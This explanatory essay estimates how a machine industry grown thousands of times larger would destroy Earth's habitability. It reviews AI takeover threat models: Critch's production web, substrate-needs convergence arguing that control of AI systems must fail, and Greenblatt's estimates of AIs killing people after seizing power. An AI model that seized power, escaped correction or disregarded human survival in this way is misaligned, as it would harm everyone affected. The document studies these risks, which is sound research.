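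Something similar happened about 252 million years ago, when magma rose through Siberia, poured out around 3 million cubic kilometres of lava, and baked the coal and salt underground. This released carbon dioxide, sulfur dioxide, and chlorine compounds that may have damaged the ozone layer. Ying Cui and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the carbon came to 36,000 billion tonnes, released at about 5 billion tonnes a year. Tropical seas warmed by around 10 °C. More than 80% of marine species and about 70% of land vertebrates died out in this *end-Permian extinction*. Forests were so badly damaged that almost no coal formed anywhere for about 10 million years.

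Justin Penn and colleagues found in 2018 that warmer water and its loss of oxygen could explain more than half of the marine extinctions at the end of the Permian. Ocean acidification, toxic metals and ultraviolet light may account for some of the others.

People already release carbon about twice as fast as Cui and colleagues estimate the Siberian eruptions did, though the world's fossil fuels hold only about a seventh as much carbon as the eruptions released. An industry ten times today's size would release carbon about 20 times as fast as the eruptions, leaving the sea less time to neutralise the acid and species less time to move. A mass extinction would be likely, although nobody can say whether it would be as severe as the end-Permian one.

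Crops and fisheries would again fail first, this time over whole regions. People could still live outdoors in cooler places, because the planet's average temperature would be about 21–25 °C, below the 27 °C at which large areas could become uninhabitable. But billions might starve before farms could move.

### A thousand times the present industry

A fusion-powered industry a thousand times the size of today's would warm the Earth by 24–28 °C, to an average of about 40 °C, or start a runaway greenhouse effect. Crops would fail first, since maize yields fall above 29 °C. Large animals would be next, because they have little skin for their weight and shed heat slowly. Small animals can shelter in burrows or move at night. People outside cooled shelters would run out of food even where they could tolerate the heat. The warming would be more than twice that of the end-Permian extinction, so more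 species would probably die out than did then.

The oceans would delay this warming. If industry had doubled every 1.2 years, the top 100 metres of the sea would be only about 5 °C warmer when industry reached this size. The rest of the warming would come over the following decades, for as long as industry kept running.

Solar panels would add less heat than fusion, but they would shade four-fifths of the planet. Photosynthesis would stop under the panels, and most animals would soon starve, whatever the temperature.

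If the industry moved as much rock for its size as today's does, the rock alone could destroy most farmland. Each year there would be enough to cover all the world's land 25 centimetres deep. Even if recycling cut this by 99%, the remaining 2.5 millimetres a year would build up far faster than soil, which usually forms at less than a tenth of a millimetre a year. The industry could pile its waste in fewer places, but the piles would soon be enormous. At the full rate, it would move as much rock in 90 years as the Siberian eruptions produced.

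### When industry uses as much energy as the Earth absorbs

An industry 6,400 times today's size would release at least five times the heat needed to start a runaway greenhouse effect. Organisms would then die largely in order of how much heat they can tolerate. Biologists know of no animal that can complete its life cycle above about 50 °C. Fungi and other organisms with complex cells stop growing at around 60 °C, and photosynthesis stops at about 73 °C.

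The extra heat would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 20 °C a year, ending photosynthesis there within about three years. If currents mixed the heat evenly through the whole ocean, photosynthesis would end in about a century. The oceans would take about another thousand years to evaporate.

The industry would probably destroy itself as well, unless it blocked sunlight or moved most of its energy use into space.

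### What would survive

This table applies the three degrees of damage to each size of industry:

| Size, compared with today | Likely survivors | Human extinction | Loss of complex life | Sterilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Most species for centuries | No | No | No |
| 10 times, clean energy | Most species, with heavy losses near mines | No | No | No |
| 10 times, fossil fuels | People in cooler regions; perhaps a minority of marine species | Unlikely | No | No |
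| 1,000 times | Microbes; some plants and small animals in the coolest places | Likely, except in shelters | Possible | No |
| 6,400 times | Microbes in deep rock | Almost certain, except in shelters | Almost certain | Only after tens of thousands of years |

The most robust estimates are those for clean energy at ten times today's size, which would add too little heat to matter much, and for the largest industry, which would add far more heat than any animal could withstand. Neither result depends on the details of the climate. The result at a thousand times today's size depends on a guess about the energy source and on a runaway threshold that models place between 500 and 1,300 times present energy use. The rock and tailings figures are the weakest, because nobody knows how much material a far larger industry would recycle. The doubling times affect when each kind of damage would begin,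 but they also rest on guesses about automation.

Whether people survived in shelters would depend on who controlled the power supply and cooling. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers a world in which AIs have seized effectively all power. If the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. AIs that cared very slightly about people might do the same damage to the Earth but keep people alive in a shelter. The notes estimate that, after such a takeover, expansion would have about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone. These estimates are guesses about what the AIs would want, and the notes describe the whole topic as very speculative.

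Even the loss of all complex life would leave many microbes. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that plants make up about 80% of the mass of living things, bacteria 13% and animals less than half a per cent. Most of the bacteria live underground, and some need no sunlight. Biologists found a species 2.8 kilometres down in a South African gold mine, living on hydrogen that forms when radiation from the rock splits water.

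Heat from the surface would take a very long time to reach such places. The time it needs to travel a distance L through rock is roughly

L² ÷ κ,

where κ, the rate at which heat spreads, is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. For one kilometre this gives 10¹² seconds, or about 30,000 years. Rock is already hotter further down, by about 25 °C per kilometre, so it passes the 122 °C limit for known life at a depth of about 4 kilometres. If the surface stayed at 400 °C, the heat would close the last habitable layer, between 3 and 4 kilometres down, after about 50,000 years.

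The industry would have stopped long before then, so the survival of these microbes would depend on whether the oceans came back. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that a cloudless atmosphere of steam would absorb about 294 watts per square metre of today's sunlight and radiate at most 282. On those figures, the Earth would stay hot without any industry and eventually become sterile. But clouds would reflect some sunlight, and a fairly small amount of reflection would let the steam cool and fall as rain. Microbes from deep rock could then spread back to the surface.

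## Whether competition or selection would push industry towards lethal conditions

Industry could become large enough to kill most life only if something kept it growing after the damage had become obvious. Writers on AI risk have described two processes that might keep it growing even if no person or machine wanted that. One is competition between automated firms, and the other is a process like natural selection that acts on individual parts of the machinery.

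### The production web and its successors

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", in which companies trade among themselves with no people involved and gradually stop serving human values. In the simplest version, a robot mine might sell iron to a robot factory, which sells diggers back to the mine. Both could grow for years without making anything that people use.

Critch's 2021 "production web" story describes how such a network might form. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and robots replace their workers, who leave with generous payments. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, society depends on the companies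 for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells this story in four versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. All four end the same way because competition rewards faster production, whoever automates first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

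The fastest version, in which factories that build other factories spread across the Earth, is hard to believe. Each factory would take about six hours to assemble and would produce five more a day. Their number would double about every nine hours, and if each covered a hectare, the descendants of a single factory would fill all the world's land in about two weeks. By comparison, Binder's shortest doubling time for a whole economy is nine months. The slower versions do not need a doubling time anywhere near nine hours.

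In 2024 Critch described a similar process as *industrial dehumanization*, in which machines gradually take over every industry needed to sustain an economy without people. He puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, in addition to a 35% chance from losing control of an early system, for a total of 85%. On these figures, people would still have a 77% chance of dying out (50 ÷ 65) if they kept control of the early systems. Critch expects most of this risk to arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

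The machines in this account may be perfectly obedient. Critch expects 1–10% of people to accept that machines will replace humanity, an attitude he calls *successionism*, and to gain power as the economy changes. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. This estimate is an impression rather than a survey result, and even 10% of people would have to prevail over the other 90%. One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction.

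Critch and Tsimerman suggest another way people could lose power. In their scenario, robots gain legal rights, and some countries ban people from owning the most intelligent ones because they consider it a form of slavery. Robots join the workforce as legal persons from 2030. They promise their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends to their creators and backers, and eventually outnumber people as customers and voters.

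The three accounts share most of their premises but support them differently:

| Premise | Production web | Industrial dehumanization | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose economic power | Firms trade with one another, and their boards cannot follow what they do | People who accept extinction steer industry | Robots earn and spend most of the money |
| The law does not stop it | Countries compete to loosen their rules | Too few people protect the industries that serve humans | People become a minority of voters |
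| People die | Farmland, water and oxygen run out | Pollution, depletion, armed conflict or all three | Mostly starvation |

### Would a firm that served its owners take part?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the best-known objection to the production web in the discussion of Critch's post. He argued that if the software running each firm is *aligned* with its owners, meaning it tries to do what they want, competition would make the firms produce and invest a lot but would not determine what they did with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the owners would want their firms to secure more, and aligned software would do so, having warned the board long before. Christiano concluded that the software in the story must be misaligned, which is a more familiar problem.

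Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. The board of a slightly misaligned firm could correct its software at regular meetings, but meetings take time, and a firm that held fewer would move faster. Each board might therefore give up some control while wishing the others would stop doing so. Critch illustrated the danger of treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned" by noting that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison fits a firm that loses a little of its owners' purpose with every decision and never recovers any. Even occasional corrections could prevent most of the loss.

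Pollution is a harder case for Christiano's objection, because a firm can serve its owners faithfully and still help to poison them. Suppose a thousand firms with separate owners share the same air. Each firm could fit filters that cost $1 million and prevent $100 million of harm, spread evenly among all the owners. A firm that did this alone would spare its own owners only $100,000 of harm, less than the filters cost. If every firm did it, each group of owners would gain $99 million after paying for the filters. An aligned firm might therefore refuse to act alone but support a law that bound everyone.

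Christiano expects aligned machines to seek agreements of this kind. Critch thinks that people are likely to fail at such bargaining without a lot of new research into how AI systems could cooperate. Governments have had mixed success in working together to limit pollution. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since eliminated almost all production of them. They have also known for decades that carbon dioxide is warming the planet, but emissions are still near their highest level ever. Ozone-destroying chemicals were much easier to replace than fossil fuels.

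Christiano also argued that it would take very few resources to preserve what people value, so the firms that did so would hardly fall behind. A simple model shows how much this matters. If a careful firm gives up a share s of its growth rate, then by the time a careless rival of the same original size has grown by a factor G, the rival will be larger by a factor of

G^s.

| Share of growth rate given up | Rival's lead after growing 10 times | After growing 1,000 times | After growing 6,400 times |
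|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% larger | 7% larger | 9% larger |
| 10% | 1.3 times as large | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 32 times | 80 times |

A firm that gave up 1% of its growth rate would still be a major competitor when industry grew large enough to boil the oceans, while one that gave up half would be almost irrelevant. This is true however fast industry grows.

Critch accepts that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thinks firms that ignored them could gain a decisive lead early on. The model supports this only if restraint is expensive at that stage. It also leaves out price competition. If two firms sell identical copper, buyers may all choose the one that charges 1% less, and the other could go bankrupt even though it was nearly as efficient.

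Real markets seldom force firms to be this efficient. A later reviewer of Critch's post considered it one of the most important on the subject, but doubted that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel.

### Which premise carries the weight

Machine tolerance matters less in these scenarios than it might appear. Most of the deaths in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario result from lost farmland, and people would still starve if machines needed clean air too. Tolerance also removes only one of a firm's reasons to stop polluting and gives it no reason to pollute.

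Some of the resources that Critch expects to run out are more vulnerable than others. Burning all the world's fossil fuels would use up only 1–2% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Farmland is much easier to lose, but farming does not end just because other uses of the land earn more. A hectare of solar panels in the United States generates roughly 900 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $36,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, while a hectare of maize sells for about $2,000. Maize still covers far more land than solar panels, because people pay for food and the demand for electricity is limited. Farming would disappear only if machines' demand for power were almost unlimited and hungry people had almost nothing to offer for land.

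The loss of human economic power is therefore the main cause of death in the starvation scenario, but it explains less about lethal pollution. As the filter example shows, people can own every firm and still choke if nobody makes the firms act together. Conversely, a state that enforced pollution limits and protected farmland could keep people alive even if they did no work and owned very little.

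The pollution scenario depends mainly on a failure of regulation. That failure would need explaining, because governments have often limited pollution despite competition between firms. The accounts offer plausible explanations: a race between countries to loosen rules, a change in who votes, or rulers who do not mind if humanity dies out. None of the accounts shows that any of these is likely. Regulation would also be more likely to fail if people lost their economic power, since they might then find it hard to keep a government on their side.

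Critch proposes that developers could give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising or killing people, and that societies could reduce competitive pressure by building institutions that reward cooperation. In 2024 he also recommended strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses would have a stake in keeping people alive. Readers asked how people could protect those industries if machine-run ones could outbid them for every resource. Critch answered that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive at all.

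### Selection among the parts

Forrest Landry's theory of substrate-needs convergence, which Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have tried to explain to other researchers, does not require rival firms or badly chosen goals. The "substrate" is the physical material that something is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence* applies the theory to AI systems that can form self-sufficient machine ecosystems. It concludes that no such system could remain compatible with biological life, and that the only way to be safe is not to build one.

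Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), sets out the argument in nine steps. With some background from Ellen, they come down to five:

1. Parts wear out, so a self-sustaining industry has to keep making new ones. For this it needs mines, chemical plants and chip factories, all in working order.
2. The parts change over time. Software learns from new data, factories produce slightly different hardware, and existing parts connect in new ways.
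3. Some changes have side effects that help the changed part to last longer or lead to more copies of it. Such parts become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
4. No control system can catch all these side effects, because its sensors are limited and its model of the world is simpler than the world.
5. Artificial parts and organisms need different conditions, so the side effects that favour the parts eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

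Suppose a smelter's control program learns to bypass the filters for a few minutes whenever they slow production. The smelter makes slightly more copper than others, so the industry copies its program, and the air gets dirtier although nobody chose to pollute it.

The theory's supporters compare such changes to cancer, in which some cells multiply at the expense of the body, and to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats less afraid of cats, which helps it reach its next host. But a changed part need not harm the machinery around it. A smelter that runs without using its filters may be good for the rest of the industry, in which case removing the program that causes this would not benefit the industry.

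Landry estimates that this process would cause the extinction of the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that it would be much faster than biological evolution because machines could reuse existing software, copy it almost perfectly, and build new hardware in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up. These reasons suggest that the process would be fast, but the 500-year figure does not follow from them.

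A standard formula from population genetics gives a sense of what the estimate requires. If a variant starts as a small fraction f of all parts and has an advantage s in each generation, it becomes common after about

ln(1/f) ÷ s generations.

A variant that starts as one part in a billion would take about 2,100 generations to spread with an advantage of 1%, or 210 with an advantage of 10%. Davidson and Hadshar think an automated factory would take roughly a year to copy itself. At one generation a year, the variant would need an advantage of about 4% to spread within 500 years. Software could go through a generation in hours. The spread could therefore take a few weeks, 500 years or several thousand years, and the formula does not cover how long the resulting pollution would take to kill anything.

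Selection would also be irrelevant to an industry that expanded as fast as it could. At Binder's growth rates, such an industry could overheat the Earth in a couple of decades, before slow drift had much effect. The theory matters most for an industry that tried to limit itself, because it predicts the limits would not last.

### Could control keep up?

Critics mostly disputed the premise about control. One argued that a single AI system that valued life and dominated the world would foresee the drift and prevent it. Others pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and cancelling small errors before they build up.

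Petillo explains the issue with two examples from physics. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but these movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit one another, even a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the forecast is useless. Supporters of the theory think that an AI system managing the whole planet would face the second kind of problem. More intelligence would not solve it, because a more intelligent system would have more parts, which could interact in many more ways.

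Redundant checks can reduce known kinds of error to almost nothing. If three independent checks each missed one fault in a million, all three would miss only one fault in 10¹⁸. Even if an industry made a trillion controllers a year for a thousand years, with one fault in each, the checks would probably catch every fault. Ellen accepts that error correction works well for bits of data and for aircraft software that does not keep changing. But he doubts that it would work for a system that keeps learning, because its designers could not say in advance what counted as an error. The checks might also miss the same faults, in which case adding more would help very little.

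One of the theory's defenders points out that a panel blew off a Boeing airliner in 2024 even though two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight. But aviation's longer record suggests that control can improve as systems become more complex. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines and regulators had a strong reason to learn from every crash, whereas a machine industry indifferent to life would have no such reason to learn from fish deaths.

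Control also doesn't have to be complete. If the industry finds and removes a share c of the harmful variants in each generation, they spread only when their advantage s is greater than roughly c. Removing 10% each generation would therefore suppress a variant with an advantage of 4%. Ellen replies that the variants the checks could not detect would remain and spread instead.

That is a serious problem for subtle faults, but a change that threatened all life would be hard to miss. Instruments can already measure the temperature of the whole planet and detect many poisons at a few parts per trillion. Ellen calls it misleading to concentrate on temperature and pressure, because machines would alter countless other conditions. But a system that valued organisms could monitor them as well as the air, and so notice harm from conditions it wasn't measuring. It might still fail to act in time, just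 as people have measured the rise in carbon dioxide continuously since 1958 without stopping it.

Another objection is that selection needs competition, and a single worldwide system would have no rivals. Supporters reply that its parts could still compete with one another, as cells do in cancer. But a larger system can also control its parts better. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people, yet Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported in 2015 that elephants seem to die of cancer less often. They have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. However, elephants acquired this protection because many of their ancestors died without it, whereas a worldwide system would have to get its own protection right without earlier failures to learn from.

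One reader compared a caring AI system to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kill his neighbours, and said that the system would shut itself down if it understood the theory. Landry answered that the comparison assumes the system cares about people. Petillo thinks the timing would matter. A system still confined to a laboratory could warn its developers and stop, but if one that already ran the world's industry tried to shut down, the parts hardest to switch off might survive.

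Machines might also leave the Earth alone and expand into space. Ellen replied that some would stay behind, and that unless virtually all of them held back, the rest would keep growing. A critic offered the sacred cows of India as an example of lasting restraint by a more powerful species. Ellen answered that people and cows need similar conditions, that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that some Indians do slaughter cattle. But 4,000 years is eight times Landry's estimate of 500 years for machines, though machines might go through more generations in that time than people have in 4,000 years. India also still has nearly 200 million cattle, so restraint can preserve a species even when some people ignore it, provided it prevents those people from growing without limit.

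Petillo aims only to show that the theory is plausible, though some of its supporters say it is provable. When a reader asked for the proof that the control needed must exceed the control available, Ellen replied that people would first have to spend considerable time understanding the argument. Without a published proof, the claim that control must fail remains a conjecture, and the case that control would be difficult is much stronger.

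### Do machines need what kills organisms?

Petillo says it is uncontroversial that machines and living things are incompatible, and points to the deadly heat and chemicals used to make silicon wafers. Ellen adds that silicon melts at over 1,400 °C and computers work best at very low temperatures, neither of which people could survive.

These examples show that some industrial processes need extreme conditions, but not that those conditions have to exist outdoors. Factories already melt silicon in furnaces while people work nearby. The furnaces are built to retain heat because any that escapes is wasted. Warming the outside air by 50 °C would save only about 1% of the energy needed to heat and melt the silicon, and it would make every computer harder to cool. No single outdoor temperature could suit both furnaces and computers, so the industry would need enclosures in any climate.

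Machines do not necessarily benefit from the conditions they tolerate. Polyethylene pipes can carry the acid from Iron Mountain, but they carry clean water just as well. Selection would favour the conditions in which machines last longest or produce most, and many of these suit people too, such as the cool, clean air in which servers do best. Drier air or less oxygen would harm organisms and slow the corrosion of outdoor equipment, but coating the equipment with zinc also slows corrosion and takes far fewer resources than changing the atmosphere.

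Part of the theory still holds if machines are merely unaffected by poisoned air or water, rather than needing it. Any part of industry that skips the clean-up would then gain a small advantage, and selection would push towards more pollution until it began to damage machines. That damage would start early for sulfur gases, which corrode servers, and much later for heat. It might never start for mercury, which does not noticeably damage finished machines at the levels found outdoors.

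## What it would cost machines to keep the Earth habitable

Some researchers think that keeping people alive would take so small a share of a machine industry's resources that the machines might do it even if they cared about people only very slightly.

In the discussion of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase AI systems' eventual resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of this gain would come from expanding without regard for the damage, because keeping the Earth livable would delay expansion, by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of the world's economic output is about $100 a year, and Christiano wrote that people would spend far more than that on preserving nature or helping aliens.

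Ryan Greenblatt developed the argument in 2025 in Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as *uploads* (computer simulations of their brains, which nobody can yet make) might take closer to a trillionth.

### Why delay is the main cost

These fractions are tiny because they compare the Earth with billions of galaxies. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies out of reach even of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent now could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube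 of its radius, setting out t years later loses a share of about

3 × t ÷ 16.5 billion.

A year's delay therefore loses one part in 5.5 billion, or three to four galaxies, and a month's loses one part in 66 billion. By the same formula, Greenblatt's billionth equals a delay of five and a half years, and the trillionth a delay of two days.

Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that each year of delay would put nearly the same share of them out of reach. Stars also burn fuel while the machines wait. The Sun has roughly 5 billion years left, so a year's delay wastes about a five-billionth of its remaining light. This could at most double the loss from delay, and smaller stars burn much more slowly.

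Leaving the Earth itself alone would cost far less than the delay, because the reachable galaxies contain at least 10²¹ stars. But that is true only if the machines leave the solar system. For a smaller industry, the Earth is a larger share of what there is to use:

| What the industry could use | Cost of leaving the Earth habitable |
|---|---|
| The Earth alone | Most of its growth: staying below 3 °C of warming limits it to about 100 times present energy use |
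| The solar system | One part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but half the material in the four rocky planets |
| All reachable galaxies | Less than one part in a billion |

People have so far had only the Earth's resources to use. Anthony Waldron and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world spends about $24 billion a year on nature reserves. That is more than 200 million times the $100 in Christiano's comparison, yet many species are still going extinct. Fully protecting them would require people to give up a lot of farmland and fuel now. A machine industry confined to the Earth would face much the same choice, and a trillionth of its resources would protect almost nothing.

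### Forests, shelters or stored minds

Preserving the living world would cost more than sheltering people, and sheltering people would cost more than uploading them. To preserve the living world, the industry would have to limit its heat, waste and use of land on the Earth and do most of its growing in space. To save only people, it could expand on the Earth at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then carry on. In the discussion of Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimated how long the first two would take:

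| What the industry keeps | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Other living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living Earth | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Under 1 in 1.8 billion | Most survive |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 66 billion | Only those in the shelters |
| Uploads | About 2 days, if the cost is a trillionth | 1 in a trillion | None needed |

The difference between shelters and uploads is probably smaller than the table suggests. Greenblatt also wrote in the discussion that machines would have to round people up in either case, so the delays seem comparable.

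An AI system that cared only slightly could therefore save people but not the rest of the living world. Suppose that preserving the Earth took a year and building shelters took a month. A system willing to give up one part in 20 billion of its resources would build the shelters, but it would have to be willing to give up almost four times as much to spare the forests and seas. It might do so if it cared what people wanted, since few would choose to live in a shelter. One reader pointed out that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would need far more resources for its plans.

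Shelters would also take a lot of energy at first. Eight billion people need about 100 watts of food energy each, or 0.8 terawatts in total. If farms under lamps turned 1% of their electricity into food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, four times present world energy use. That is about 40% of the energy of an industry ten times today's size, but only 0.4% of the energy of one a thousand times today's size. Shelters would therefore take the smallest share of the industry's energy if they were built just before the surface became unlivable, but any mistake at that point could kill billions.

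Greenblatt does not count people as dead if they agreed to become uploads. People uploaded against their will do count as dead, unless they would accept it on reflection, and so do people whose uploads nobody ever runs. Another reader expected many people, especially religious ones, to find uploading more frightening than death. If only uploads remained, the human species would be biologically extinct.

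### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

Greenblatt's estimates all assume an AI takeover. On that assumption, the notes give an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.70

Greenblatt then makes two small adjustments. The AIs might care much more than slightly, which lowers the 20% to about 15%, and they might not want to expand quickly at all. Together, these adjustments raise the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

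The notes add two other ways that people could die:

| Cause | Chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that the expansion has not already killed everyone. If the three causes were independent, the total chance of extinction would be

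1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22,

which is close to the 25% that Greenblatt gives. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%. Industrial expansion causes more than half of these deaths.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of at least slight concern. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, and with the same 15% chance that slight concern is not enough, the chance that the expansion would spare most people is only about 13%, plus any cases in which the AIs chose not to expand.

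Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness to reach the 85%. Aliens who cared about humanity might later compensate the AIs for having kept it alive. The AIs might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Nobody has found any aliens or observed a trade of this kind between civilisations, so very little evidence supports this part of the estimate.

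In the later discussion of Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive at about 35%. Greenblatt put the chance that trade would give them reason to spend that much at about 75%, but only if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. One part in 10 billion is equivalent to about six and a half months of delay, which is more than enough for shelters but not enough to preserve the Earth if that required a year's delay.

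Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that rapid expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of the chance of something like extinction to about 25%.

### When the cost would be higher

Greenblatt allows three exceptions in which slight concern would not be enough. The first is an impatient AI, which values resources less the later it gets them. If it values them less by a share r for each year it has to wait, a short delay of t years costs it about

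(r + 1 ÷ 5.5 billion) × t.

At a rate of 3% a year, a one-month delay loses the AI 0.25% of everything it hopes to gain, more than 100 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Greenblatt puts the threshold for danger at a loss of one part in a million per month, which takes a rate of only about 0.001% a year.

Greenblatt argues that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would care less about resources in the distant future and be more willing to accept a deal with people. Impatience offers less protection if people lose power gradually, as in Critch's production web. Companies today often expect returns of 5–10% a year, and if automated companies kept those targets, they would be far too impatient for the argument to work.

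A race between AIs is the second exception. A delay that would matter little if the whole industry shared it can put a single competitor well behind. If rivals double in size every 1.2 years, one that pauses for a month falls about 5% behind, and one that pauses for three years ends up less than a fifth as large as the others. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An agreement for every competitor to pause would remove the disadvantage, if they could enforce it.

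The third exception is that AIs might never get round to acting on such a small concern. People and organisations are usually bad at pursuing tiny goals largely unrelated to their main work, because even a task that needs few resources takes somebody's attention. Greenblatt thinks AIs in the middle of a huge expansion might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Why a low price might not be enough

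Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued in 2024 that machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would leave a gap for the Earth only if they wanted the Earth to have light. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this to the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion. That share is $77, but Arnault will not send strangers $77 just because he can easily afford it.

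Some readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, a far larger share of his wealth. The objection shows that powerful agents often give away small shares of what they own. But rich donors choose their own causes, so it does not show that people would benefit.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could pay for their sunlight by trading with AIs. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the law does not guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of their hay.

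In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that does not care about people at all would not have to choose between the energy in living things and the energy in sunlight, because it could use both. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning the life on a square metre of ground would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. This is about right for land. All the world's plants hold very roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which is as much energy as people now use in 33 years but only as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. Coal, oil and gas hold about ten times as much and are easier to collect. Burning the living world would therefore speed up an AI's expansion very little, though an AI with no concern for life might still do it.

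Soares says the post leaves open the separate question of whether an AI would have some slight concern. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In the discussion of the post, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but he expected the AI to build an improved copy of humanity rather than keep the original.

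Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, that niceness does not lie on a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not 95% nice. On another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, most probably by consuming the Earth for resources. They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

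A reader of Redwood Research's notes questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spend even a tiny share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, the AI might prefer to use every galaxy for something else.

Greenblatt replied that this describes a different kind of concern. People often put up with small costs to avoid harming others, and even those who try to maximise total welfare probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. If an AI's concern works this way, it only has to accept losing less than a billionth. If it compares every use of its resources, as the fruit buyer does, it has to value the living Earth more than the ten or so galaxies it would lose in three years. Greenblatt thinks the first kind of concern could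 easily arise in training. Another reader objected that people are its only example, and that AIs develop under very different conditions.

### Would people fight back?

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, objected in 2026 that people are unlikely to die passively from industrial growth. They would fight desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. They might win before the AI became too powerful, or the AI might exterminate them to end the threat. For industry to kill billions by accident, people would have to lose all power almost at once, to an AI that cared enough to avoid killing them during the takeover but not enough to protect them afterwards.

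Levin therefore expects superintelligent AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody while many of the rest kill everyone on board. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it leaves nobody alive, or only a few people in something like a zoo. If an AI did take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50%.

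This objection is strongest if the takeover is sudden, because people would still have armies and could see the danger. It is weaker if people have slowly handed over factories, power plants and weapons to machines before the worst damage begins. People have also lived with lethal pollution for decades without taking up arms, often because it builds up slowly and they rely on the industry that causes it.

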